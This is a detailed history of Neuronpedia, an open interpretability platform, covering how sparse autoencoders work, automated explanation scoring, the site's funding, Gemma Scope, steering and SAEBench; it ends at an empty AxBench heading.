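# Neuronpedia: a shared platform for sparse autoencoder and interpretability research, 2023 to 2026

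## What sparse autoencoders are, and how Neuronpedia began as a game (2023)

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website where people can look up, test and alter what goes on inside AI language models. It combines a public database of measurements from inside models with tools that, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, people can use without any setup or specialised chips of their own.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, and for its first months it was a game. Players read text fragments that activated a single unit in a language model, then typed a guess at what the unit responded to. The site later switched to a different kind of unit, the feature of a sparse autoencoder, because of how language models store information.

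### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model small enough to run without a graphics chip, uses 768 numbers per token. Each of its twelve layers reads the list and updates the numbers by adding to them. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and any number the model computes along the way an activation.

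Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP. It produces one activation per token, and people say the neuron fires when its activation is well above zero.

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. This works only sometimes, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label covers all four, and a label for only one would mislead anyone who used it to predict the neuron's behaviour.

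One likely cause is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts, so concepts that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues add a second cause, which applies even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours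 the neuron that responds to two kinds of input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations, then researchers would want to label these directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large set of them from a model's activations, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

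For example, Joseph Bloom trained and released an SAE for each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each SAE takes in the 768 numbers of the residual stream at one token and has 32 times as many features, or 24,576. Bloom rounds this to 25,000, and Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page lists the exact number for layer 6.

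Write **x** for the 768 numbers. The encoder computes an activation for every feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

In words, it subtracts a fixed offset from **x**, takes a different weighted sum of the result for each feature, adds a second offset, and replaces anything negative with zero (that last step is the ReLU). The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features that remain:

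$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each **d**ᵢ is itself a list of 768 numbers, the direction that belongs to feature *i*. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, there would be endless ways to reconstruct 768 numbers perfectly from 24,576 directions, nearly all of them meaningless. The penalty grows with the total feature activation, so training favors solutions that use few features at a time. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The directions must keep a fixed length of one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking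 the activations and stretching the directions to compensate.

At layer 6, Bloom's SAE represents each token's 768 numbers using about 50 active features on average, roughly one in 500 of those available. Across the layers, the average ranges from 12 to 71 in Bloom's table, although the post's summary gives the range as 5 to 70.

The SAE's reconstruction is good but imperfect, and it leaves out information that GPT-2 Small uses. When Bloom replaced the real layer 6 activations with the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.44, and at the worst layer it reached 3.57. One reader objected that a rise of 0.3 was about the gap between a model with 410 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections of text, but Bloom agreed to call the scores good only relative to earlier attempts.

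An SAE also doesn't label the features it finds. It represents feature 1681 at layer 5 as a list of numbers, and someone has to read the texts on which the feature fires to notice that they are about Star Wars. With tens of thousands of features per layer, people or software have to examine a great many texts.

### Explaining neurons automatically

OpenAI had faced the same labelling problem with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to label them. Researchers now call this general approach auto-interp.

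GPT-4 first sees a few excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly, with the neuron's activation noted for the tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the number at five excerpts of 64 tokens each. From these GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then receives the explanation and some test text, without the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*, taken over all the tokens *t*:

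$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. The score measures only the pattern, so multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change it.

The choice of test text matters a good deal because neurons fire rarely, and a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes five strongly activating excerpts with five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter test from OpenAI's paper, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test was too expensive to run widely,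 so OpenAI used the correlation instead.

In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. It reported that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, but it considered most of those neurons not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

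In the paper, the average neuron at layer 10 had a top-and-random score of 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718, as Atkinson and Feucht report. The search optimised for the score itself, so a high figure was to be expected, but the size of the gap suggests that combinations of neurons were better to label than single neurons.

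### The game

Crowdsourcing explanations of neurons might be worthwhile if people explained them better than GPT-4 did. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) credits informal advice from William Saunders, who had devised OpenAI's simulation and scoring method. Lin took OpenAI's data and code, added data from Neuroscope, a catalogue of neurons by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and first built a plain reference site. He turned it into a word game within about three weeks.

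Each puzzle in the game was a neuron, with its strongest activations as clues. The player voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. The first campaign covered layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. According to the notes to Neuronpedia's scorer, the server sent the player's explanation to GPT-4, which simulated the neuron on its top 20 excerpts of 64 tokens each. The score was the correlation between the simulated and actual activations, from −1 to 1. Each score cost about 30 cents. Lin paid for the scoring himself in the first weeks, and he limited players to three new explanations a day, then ten.

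Later in 2023 the site became a pixel-art role-playing game with potions, pets, a leaderboard and a second mode in which players checked other people's explanations. It also added its first SAE features, roughly 3,000, from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart, who co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

The scorer tended to favor explanations that matched single words. One neuron at layer 6 fired on the token "she" only when it began the word "shelled". GPT-4's explanation, which was about female pronouns, still got the top score because the simulator predicted activity on the token "she" in the excerpts, and the neuron was active there. Lin judged a player's lower-ranked explanation to be far better.

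It is unclear how many explanations the game collected. At the public release in 2023, Lin counted more than 3,000 from the beta period. An undated update on Neuronpedia's page at the funding site Manifund, apparently from early 2024, gives about 20,000. Lin's history of March 2025 gives "over 10,000 user-submitted explanations". The first figure may be an earlier count. The later two conflict unless the 20,000 included explanations that GPT-4 wrote, which is unclear from the update.

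### What beating GPT-4 meant

Lin reported in 2023 that over half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, and in 2025 gave the figure as half. These results show that volunteers could compete with GPT-4 on the game's own measure. However, most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, and players had the advantage of seeing existing explanations before they wrote their own. Players would also win about half the time if they and GPT-4 were equally good and chance decided each result.

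Explanations that scored well could still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring explanations, all at 0.8 or above, on new sentences. Neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases where the neurons did fire. Within this group, higher-scoring explanations were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). The researchers also found no evidence that changing a neuron changed the model's behaviour in the way its explanation implied.

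Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but it can still get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in ten excerpts. The game's scorer used no random excerpts, so it was no more likely to catch the mistake.

Even OpenAI's mixed test could reward predictions that ignored the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, where each file lists the strongly activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts, without using the explanation, reached a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, and it would have been useless in the game, where every excerpt was strongly activating.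 Still, a raw simulation score is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

### Objections and money

Anton Makiievskyi commented on Manifund that he wanted to play more of the game but doubted that it was useful. He asked why naming neurons would help AI safety and whether the network could write the explanation itself.

Lin, who said he was no expert, answered that lessons from small models might carry over to larger ones. If people could identify a neuron or group of neurons behind violent actions, for instance, developers might reduce its influence, perhaps with some harm elsewhere in the model. He agreed that GPT-4 already wrote explanations, but said they weren't very good, which was why the game asked for human help. He also conceded that the site would probably have to move beyond single neurons, a risk he had listed at launch. It did move on, and returned to neurons only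 in November 2026.

Lin's answer about GPT-4 was fair in 2023, since OpenAI had said much the same, but it became outdated. The research group EleutherAI later found that language models' explanations resembled people's, and estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Neuronpedia still offers a version of OpenAI's method that Lin modified, and the recent entries on its *oai_token-act-pair* page come from models such as GPT-5. Makiievskyi's second question was the better guide to where the labels would come from.

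The game's first outside funding was a retroactive grant of $2,500 from Austin Chen, who had a budget to give away on Manifund. Chen estimated the market price of the work Lin had already done at $10,000 to $20,000. The main reason for the grant was the quality of the website, which Chen felt more able to judge than the research. Lin had also built a working demo before asking for funds and had a record of finishing apps. These were good reasons to back Lin, but Chen was unsure whether the game was fun enough to spread and even less sure that it would help technical safety research.

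A larger sum came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. One of its funds gave Lin a three-month grant. This was probably the grant from "EV" that another commenter on Manifund congratulated him on, though neither of them spelled out the initials. Lin replied that it lowered his request by $25,000. By 9 February 2024, when he was already turning from the game to a tool for researchers, all the earlier funding had run out and he was paying for the site himself.

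## The March 2024 relaunch as a research platform

Lin had hoped to collect enough scored explanations from the game to train a language model that could explain neurons accurately by itself. In 2025, he wrote that the game had been interesting but had served only one part of one research question, and that he had wanted to help more researchers.

The game also had a design problem because neurons lack the right answer that makes word games satisfying. In Neuronpedia's 2023 release announcement, Lin listed the conflict between fun and usefulness among the game's most significant flaws, although he thought clever design could overcome it. Polysemantic neurons were another flaw. SAE features were less polysemantic, but the site had only about 3,000 of them, and about 800 of those fired rather weakly.

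Joseph Bloom supplied far more. He was a former computational biologist studying SAEs under Neel Nanda at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When Bloom published his SAEs for GPT-2 Small in early February 2024, Lin put the first 3,000 or so features of each layer on Neuronpedia without asking. Lin announced this in a comment under Bloom's post, hoping Bloom wouldn't mind. He didn't know how to credit the work, so he called the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and Neuronpedia still uses the name.

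Bloom and Lin then uploaded the rest, bringing the total to 294,912 features, with 24,576 in each of twelve layers. Lin's update on Manifund rounds this to "~295,000 dashboards". Bloom handled high-level direction and product management, while Lin worked full-time on engineering and design.

### The case for shared infrastructure

Bloom's own release shows why researchers might want such a site. Training an SAE of this size took him about three hours, but displaying the results was harder. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* came with downloadable dashboards for two complete layers and the first 5,000 features of a third, less than a fifth of all the features. Bloom was still trying to make the dashboard code fast enough to keep up with training.

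According to Neuronpedia's launch post of 25 March 2024, it was already difficult to generate, store, label and organise the data on each of the many features in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, and it would get harder as researchers trained more SAEs on larger models. Lin added in a funding proposal on Neuronpedia that the growing volume of data would shut out researchers who lacked good engineers. If one site stored the data and ran the models, each researcher wouldn't have to build the same system again.

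Lin and Bloom took their main analogy from biology, where researchers share large databases of genes, proteins and diseases. Bloom had earlier compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which lets researchers find some treatments they would otherwise miss, though it doesn't cure a disease by itself.

The analogy to a gene database also has a weakness. Gene databases are useful because different laboratories that sequence the same organism get nearly the same result. Bloom wrote in February that SAE researchers should look for equivalent evidence by training many SAEs on one model and checking that they agree. He also noted that one or two errors in a DNA sequence can be enough to kill a bacterium built from it, so a fairly accurate measurement may still be useless for some purposes. In March 2024, Neuronpedia was building a shared database before anyone knew how reproducible its entries were, so the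 entries were less like genes than the analogy implied. Building it was still defensible, because a shared site also makes it easier to compare SAEs.

Lin and Bloom admitted that they didn't know which tools researchers would need. They planned to release tools quickly, ask for feedback and drop whatever didn't help. They wrote that Neuronpedia would be doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete", and they expected even some successful tools to be useful only briefly. For example, a chart built to test one hypothesis loses most of its value once researchers have settled the question.

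This makes sense for tools but less so for data, because a paper's link to a feature is useful only while the feature's page exists. Neuronpedia seems to have treated tools and data differently. Its page for GPT-2 Small still listed Bloom's February 2024 SAEs in November 2026.

### Reading a dashboard

The basic unit of the relaunched site was the feature dashboard, a page of statistics and example texts for one feature. Anthropic designed the format, Callum McDougall reproduced it in an open-source program called SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia used that program to generate its pages. By the relaunch, the site hosted more than 600,000 dashboards, covering Bloom's features and a second set that Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski had trained on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers.

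Feature 7013 at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small is a convenient example. At the top of its page, Neuronpedia gives two suggested labels: "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". Below them are the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The first five of each are:

| Promoted token | Score | Suppressed token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
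| neurons | 3.47 | Vend | −0.85 |
| neuron | 3.05 | aid | −0.77 |
| neuronal | 2.27 | weather | −0.72 |
| hippocamp | 1.71 | edd | −0.72 |
| cortical | 1.69 | Carnival | −0.71 |

These scores are changes in logits. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a candidate for the next token, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The software multiplies the feature's direction **d**ᵢ by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final residual stream into logits:

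$$\Delta\,\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This treats the feature as if it acted directly on the output, ignoring what the layers in between do with it. The promoted tokens have an obvious theme, which continues further down the list with "synaptic", "hippocampus" and "dopamine". The suppressed tokens have no visible theme and much smaller scores, so they are probably noise.

At layer 0, even the promoted list is poor evidence of how a feature affects GPT-2's predictions, though it is good evidence of what the feature is about. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. A feature that detects the word "neurons" in the input will therefore tend to promote "neurons" and similar words in this calculation, whether or not the model is about to write them.

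The next line gives the activation density, 0.033%, which means the feature fires on about one token in 3,000. Bloom considered features that fire on more than one token in 100 generally uninterpretable and wanted most features to fire on fewer than one in 1,000, so this feature is in the range Bloom wanted. But ordinary web text probably mentions neurons much less often than once every 3,000 tokens. If so, the feature also fires on other words, and neither label covers them.

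Another problem with the first label is that the feature can't detect a "brain-related context". According to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, the SAE reads the residual stream before GPT-2's first layer. Attention hasn't yet moved information between positions, so each position holds information only about its own token and its place in the text. The feature would respond to "neurons" in the same way in an article about artificial neural networks. Whoever or whatever wrote the label presumably saw excerpts about brains and described those, and a reader who didn't know where layer 0 sits could easily believe the label.

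The largest part of a dashboard is usually a set of excerpts on which the feature fires strongly, with its activation marked on each token. Neuronpedia found these by running the SAE over random samples of the model's training data. Some dashboards also compare the feature with individual neurons. For one feature in Pythia-70M, another small language model, the best-matching neuron makes up only 1.2% of the feature's direction, so the feature doesn't correspond to a single neuron. That dashboard uses 32,768 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. A feature that fired on one token in 100,000 would appear about 42 times in that sample, which is enough to fill a page but too few to show everything the feature responds to.

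### Testing, searching and sharing

The strongest examples may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a feature responds to science fiction in general, but most strongly to Star Wars. The top excerpts would all be about Star Wars, and a reader would label it a Star Wars feature. Bloom had warned in February that such examples "can be very misleading", and suggested thinking about Berkson's paradox, in which a pattern appears only because of how the cases were selected.

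Neuronpedia ran GPT-2 Small and the SAEs on its own servers, so anyone could type in a sentence and see how strongly a feature fired on each token. In a demonstration, Lin and Bloom took a layer 9 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars and tried a sentence mentioning Obi-Wan and Palpatine. The feature fired on the names. This was an easy test, because the label predicted that the feature would fire on that sentence. A sentence about Star Trek would have been a more informative test. Lin and Bloom called typing in text a weak form of red-teaming (deliberately looking for failures) and considered having GPT-4 write harder tests.

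A second tool, live inference, let the user enter a sentence and searched Bloom's nearly 300,000 features for those that fired most strongly on it. The user could restrict the search to certain layers or tokens, or rank features by their total activation over several tokens. The tool is useful for research on circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an answer, because the researcher starts with a prompt and doesn't know which features to look up. The searches also put a load on the servers. Once, while Lin was asleep, somebody ran many searches at the same time, which triggered a software bug and took the search server down.

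The automatic labels, which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with OpenAI's method, were weaker, and the launch post describes them as "not currently amazing". Users could vote on them or add their own, as they had in the game. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, describes scores of up to 100 for some of the explanations. An explanation Lin wrote for Bloom's Star Wars feature at layer 5 had scored 96, though the scores had the weaknesses already described for neurons.

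Users could browse the labels on a map made with UMAP, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. They could select a cluster of features on the map and save it as a list, which other people could open and comment on. Every feature and list had its own link. Bloom had already used lists in a research post, so readers could inspect the features he wrote about.

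Neuronpedia also had an API, initially very simple, that let programs request its data directly. When a commenter on the launch post wanted to download the labels for an experiment, Bloom passed on Lin's instructions to add a short piece of text to the address of any feature page, which made the server return the same data in a format that programs can read. Lin asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send large datasets himself. Neuronpedia now calls this the world's first interpretability API and dates it to March 2024. That may be right, but at the launch it was mainly a convenient way to look up one feature at a time.

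Researchers couldn't yet upload SAEs themselves, so they filled in a short form and the team loaded the weights into Bloom's code by hand. Bloom estimated a wait of one to two weeks, or perhaps days if the SAE resembled those already on the site. Lin sometimes added work without waiting for a form. He added about 22,000 dashboards for transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, and then told the researchers who had trained them. As expected, other groups went on to produce SAEs worth hosting, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists further releases from Apollo Research in May 2024 and OpenAI in June.

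### Doubts about the method

Lin and Bloom described themselves as "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs. In their launch post, they asked "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that Neuronpedia should then help people find this out quickly, by comparing SAEs with other techniques and looking for cases where SAEs fail. The site was only partly ready for this. Users could test individual features and compare sets of SAEs, but benchmarks were still future work, and a collection of interesting features isn't evidence that another method would have done worse.

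They also wrote that Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organisation. They wanted first to test whether the site could speed up valuable research, and they left open a more ambitious aim. Lin's motives clearly included safety, since he said in 2025 that the site's purpose was to improve the chance of aligning powerful models, so the distinction was about what they could promise.

Safety research can also help people build dangerous systems, a risk known as dual use. Neuronpedia's developers judged that the benefits of SAEs outweighed the harms, but that this might change. They planned to consult other interpretability researchers before being the first to publish a technique or making a significant advance. This was a fairly light commitment because the site mostly hosted work that other people had already published.

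One commenter worried that SAEs might find structure in the text rather than in the network. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE could merge them into one feature even though the model handles them separately.

The sparsity penalty can favor merging concepts that nearly always appear together. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with an activation of 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature of length one pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41.

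Bloom began his reply, which he called "somewhat stream of consciousness", with an experiment in which Anthropic trained SAEs on an untrained model with random weights. The features looked different in some respects from those of trained models. Many fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and others on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. Bloom wanted more such experiments, to find classes of complex features that appear only in trained models, or features that researchers could connect to circuits they understood.

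He then questioned whether the two possibilities were easy to separate. A language model would be expected to learn the structure of its data, so finding that structure in an SAE doesn't show that the SAE has failed to capture how the model works. The difficult case is structure that the SAE captures but the model never uses, and Bloom wasn't sure what observation would reveal it. Models' token representations are also already highly structured, and without good metrics nobody could say how much SAEs added to existing methods. He accepted that the penalty made merged features a reasonable concern, but found it far from obvious how to think about them in practice. He ended by saying he was a bit confused about what the question meant and that people needed to define their terms.

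This answer was candid but didn't resolve the objection, which also affects how much a dashboard can show. Feature 7013 looks convincing, but Anthropic found the same kind of single-word feature in a model with random weights. The related words in feature 7013's promoted list reflect something GPT-2 learned, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses the feature to compute anything.

A reader of Bloom's February post had raised a related point about reconstruction errors, noting that almost any method gives a perfect reconstruction on a narrow enough set of texts. With a single token, one could call the model's entire list of activations a "feature" and explain nothing. The reader thought that a network must reuse general algorithms across many tasks, so features that don't reconstruct its activations well over all kinds of text probably don't capture those algorithms. Another participant replied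 that large models might owe their abilities to a huge number of simple tricks, and that uses such as monitoring or lie detection don't need near-perfect reconstruction, but conceded that either view of how models work was hard to prove. If the reader's view is right, good explanations of individual features could still give unreliable predictions about a model's behaviour in new situations.

### Money and milestones

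Lin had spent the earlier grants by the time he wrote his proposal in February 2024. He was working more than 70 hours a week, doing all the coding, design, maintenance and support while also looking for grants. He asked for $250,000 to cover one year. The proposal page lists that year as February 2023 to February 2024, presumably a mistake for 2024 to 2025.

Lin budgeted $90,000 a year for taxes. Each month, he budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases, $3,000 for contractors and other help, and $5,000 to $7,000 for living costs. With taxes, the total was $222,000 to $270,000 a year. He called the request close to the minimum and said that $500,000 would be ideal, partly so that he could delegate work. Larger models would also cost more to host, because GPT-2 XL needed expensive graphics chips while GPT-2 Small could run on ordinary processors.

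The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, gave Neuronpedia one year of funding. The amount doesn't seem to be public. Zhang (2024) published a list of the fund's grants that runs to April 2024, but it doesn't include Neuronpedia or Lin. Recipients can ask for anonymity or for no public report, and the list would also miss any later payment.

The grant was a reasonably good sign for the project. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund accepted 19.3% of applications over those eleven months. It had also raised its standard for interpretability grants because the field now had more funding and jobs from other sources. Austin Chen, the game's first outside funder, later called his own grant one of the most prescient he had made.

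Lin's proposal also set two milestones. Neuronpedia would publish a technical note by 1 July 2024 with three case studies of how it had accelerated research, focusing on exploring, searching and red-teaming features. A second note with three more case studies would follow by 1 October, perhaps on comparing features across layers or models. Neither note appears on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, whose earliest post dates from 31 March 2025. Lin may have published something similar elsewhere, or dropped the plan as the site changed. The case studies might have shown whether Neuronpedia made anyone's research faster, which can't be judged from the number of dashboards on the site.

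## Gemma Scope, tests of sparse autoencoders and open code (mid-2024 to March 2025)

During 2024 Lin and Bloom's partnership became a nonprofit, Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, an open-source library for training and using SAEs. SAELens started as Bloom's own project, and in April 2026 Neuronpedia's setup instructions still listed it under Bloom's personal GitHub account, although Decode Research's GitHub page now hosts the code. Neuronpedia relies on SAELens to load many of the SAEs it displays.

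Decode Research's founding date is unclear. In July 2024, Google DeepMind thanked Lin, Bloom and a third colleague, Curt Tigges, "at Neuronpedia", and a funder listed Decode Research by name later that year.

### People and money

Both of Lin's early colleagues have since left. Bloom now runs a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that he was sad to hear Tigges had moved on, since Tigges was the main person at Decode with a research background. Nanda was commenting on *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, a Manifund funding proposal that he had asked David Chanin to submit. Chanin had studied feature absorption, a flaw in SAEs, and later became the main developer of SAELens. Nanda funded the proposal in full, giving $6,800 according to Manifund's record of his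 donations.

Decode receives donations through Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts money for a project and handles its accounts and legal duties. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the site's primary contributor and says there are no current plans to make money from it.

The largest grant with a public amount came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended that he give Decode $133,000 for general support. This was about 60% of the lowest annual budget Lin had drawn up in February 2024, when he was the only full-time worker. Small donations probably add little, since *Decode*, the organisation's donation page at Every.org, shows Chanin as the only donor.

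Anthropic, whose methods Neuronpedia hosts, is one of its supporters. Neuronpedia's home page lists the company with Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (another AI safety fund), Manifund and others, but doesn't give amounts. In November 2026, five of the nine releases featured on that page came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Lin didn't mention Anthropic in the March 2025 acknowledgements, so its support may have begun later. There is no obvious sign that the money has influenced what the site shows, but the support is relevant to anyone using Neuronpedia to compare methods.

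### Gemma Scope

Decode's first very large project came from Google DeepMind. On 31 July 2024, the company's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for two of its open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (the names give the approximate number of parameters, in billions). Earlier work had mostly covered tiny models or a single layer of a larger one. Gemma Scope had SAEs for every layer of both models, including separate ones for the attention and MLP outputs, so researchers could follow a concept from one layer to the next.

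The collection has more than 30 million features, about a hundred times as many as Bloom's set for GPT-2 Small, though Google DeepMind warned that many probably overlap. Training it took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, an amount it compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Few academic groups had the resources to do this, so a public release was particularly valuable.

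Gemma Scope also used a newer kind of SAE. The sparsity penalty in Bloom's SAEs had a side effect, which was to push the activations of useful features below their proper values. Gemma Scope's SAEs replace the ReLU with a function called JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own threshold θ:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

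Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty counts the active features, regardless of how strongly they fire. This helps the SAE detect whether a feature is present without underestimating its strength.

Neuronpedia supplied the interactive demo and the pages for browsing the features. In its proposal to Manifund, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, it planned 40 million dashboards with automatic labels, roughly 60 times as many as the site had at the relaunch. About 20% were ready when Lin wrote the proposal. It is unclear why Neuronpedia planned more dashboards than Google DeepMind's 30 million features, though it was still hiding some of the SAEs at the time.

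Nanda expected to pay for at least part of this work, so he would have been funding dashboards that displayed his own team's SAEs. His public donation record has no grant under that title, so the money may have come from someone else. The arrangement made sense either way, but Nanda had a stake in Decode's work when he praised it, however well deserved the praise was.

A sequel, Gemma Scope 2, covers ten Gemma 3 models, with a pretrained and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it has more than 64 million features, including those of transcoders. At this scale, displaying the features again took longer than releasing them. Google DeepMind had finished the weights by late January 2026, but Neuronpedia was still uploading dashboards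 and labels for some of the models and hoped to finish by 14 February.

### Steering

The demo also let people change a model's behaviour, which is a stronger test of a feature than reading its examples. If a feature really represents cats, increasing it should make the model write about cats. Researchers call this steering. In the simplest version, the software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token while the model runs:

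$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The later layers then read **x**′ instead of **x**. The number α sets the strength, and Neuronpedia's users can adjust it themselves.

Anthropic used a slightly different version, called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at α whatever the text. The software computes the SAE's reconstruction with the changed activation, then adds back whatever the original reconstruction had missed. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, leaving

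$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

So clamping also adds a multiple of the direction, but the multiple is smaller where the feature is already active.

Choosing α is difficult because a value that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model ignore the user's question or write nonsense. A striking example on a steering page may depend on a carefully chosen α, and it doesn't show whether asking the model to talk about cats would have worked better.

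### Comparing SAEs with each other

Lin and Bloom had wanted Neuronpedia to help test SAEs. Both worked on *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the first big attempt to measure SAE quality, as did Tigges and Chanin. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs of eight types, and Lin built the site where people can browse the results.

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench includes these measures and adds seven other kinds of test. One is automatic labelling, and another checks whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a known concept. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Other tests involve removing knowledge from a model and removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

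One of the tests checks for feature absorption, the problem Chanin studied. An SAE might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by letting the "short" feature represent both facts. The more general feature then does not activate on "short", so its label, "words beginning with S", is wrong, but its strongest examples would not show the error.

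SAEBench's main finding was that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features and must reconstruct the activations reasonably well with the smaller sets alone. They did slightly worse than other SAEs on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Chanin later added a collection of them to Neuronpedia.

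This helped people choose between SAEs, but an SAE can rank first among SAEs and still be worse than a much cheaper method.

### AxBench

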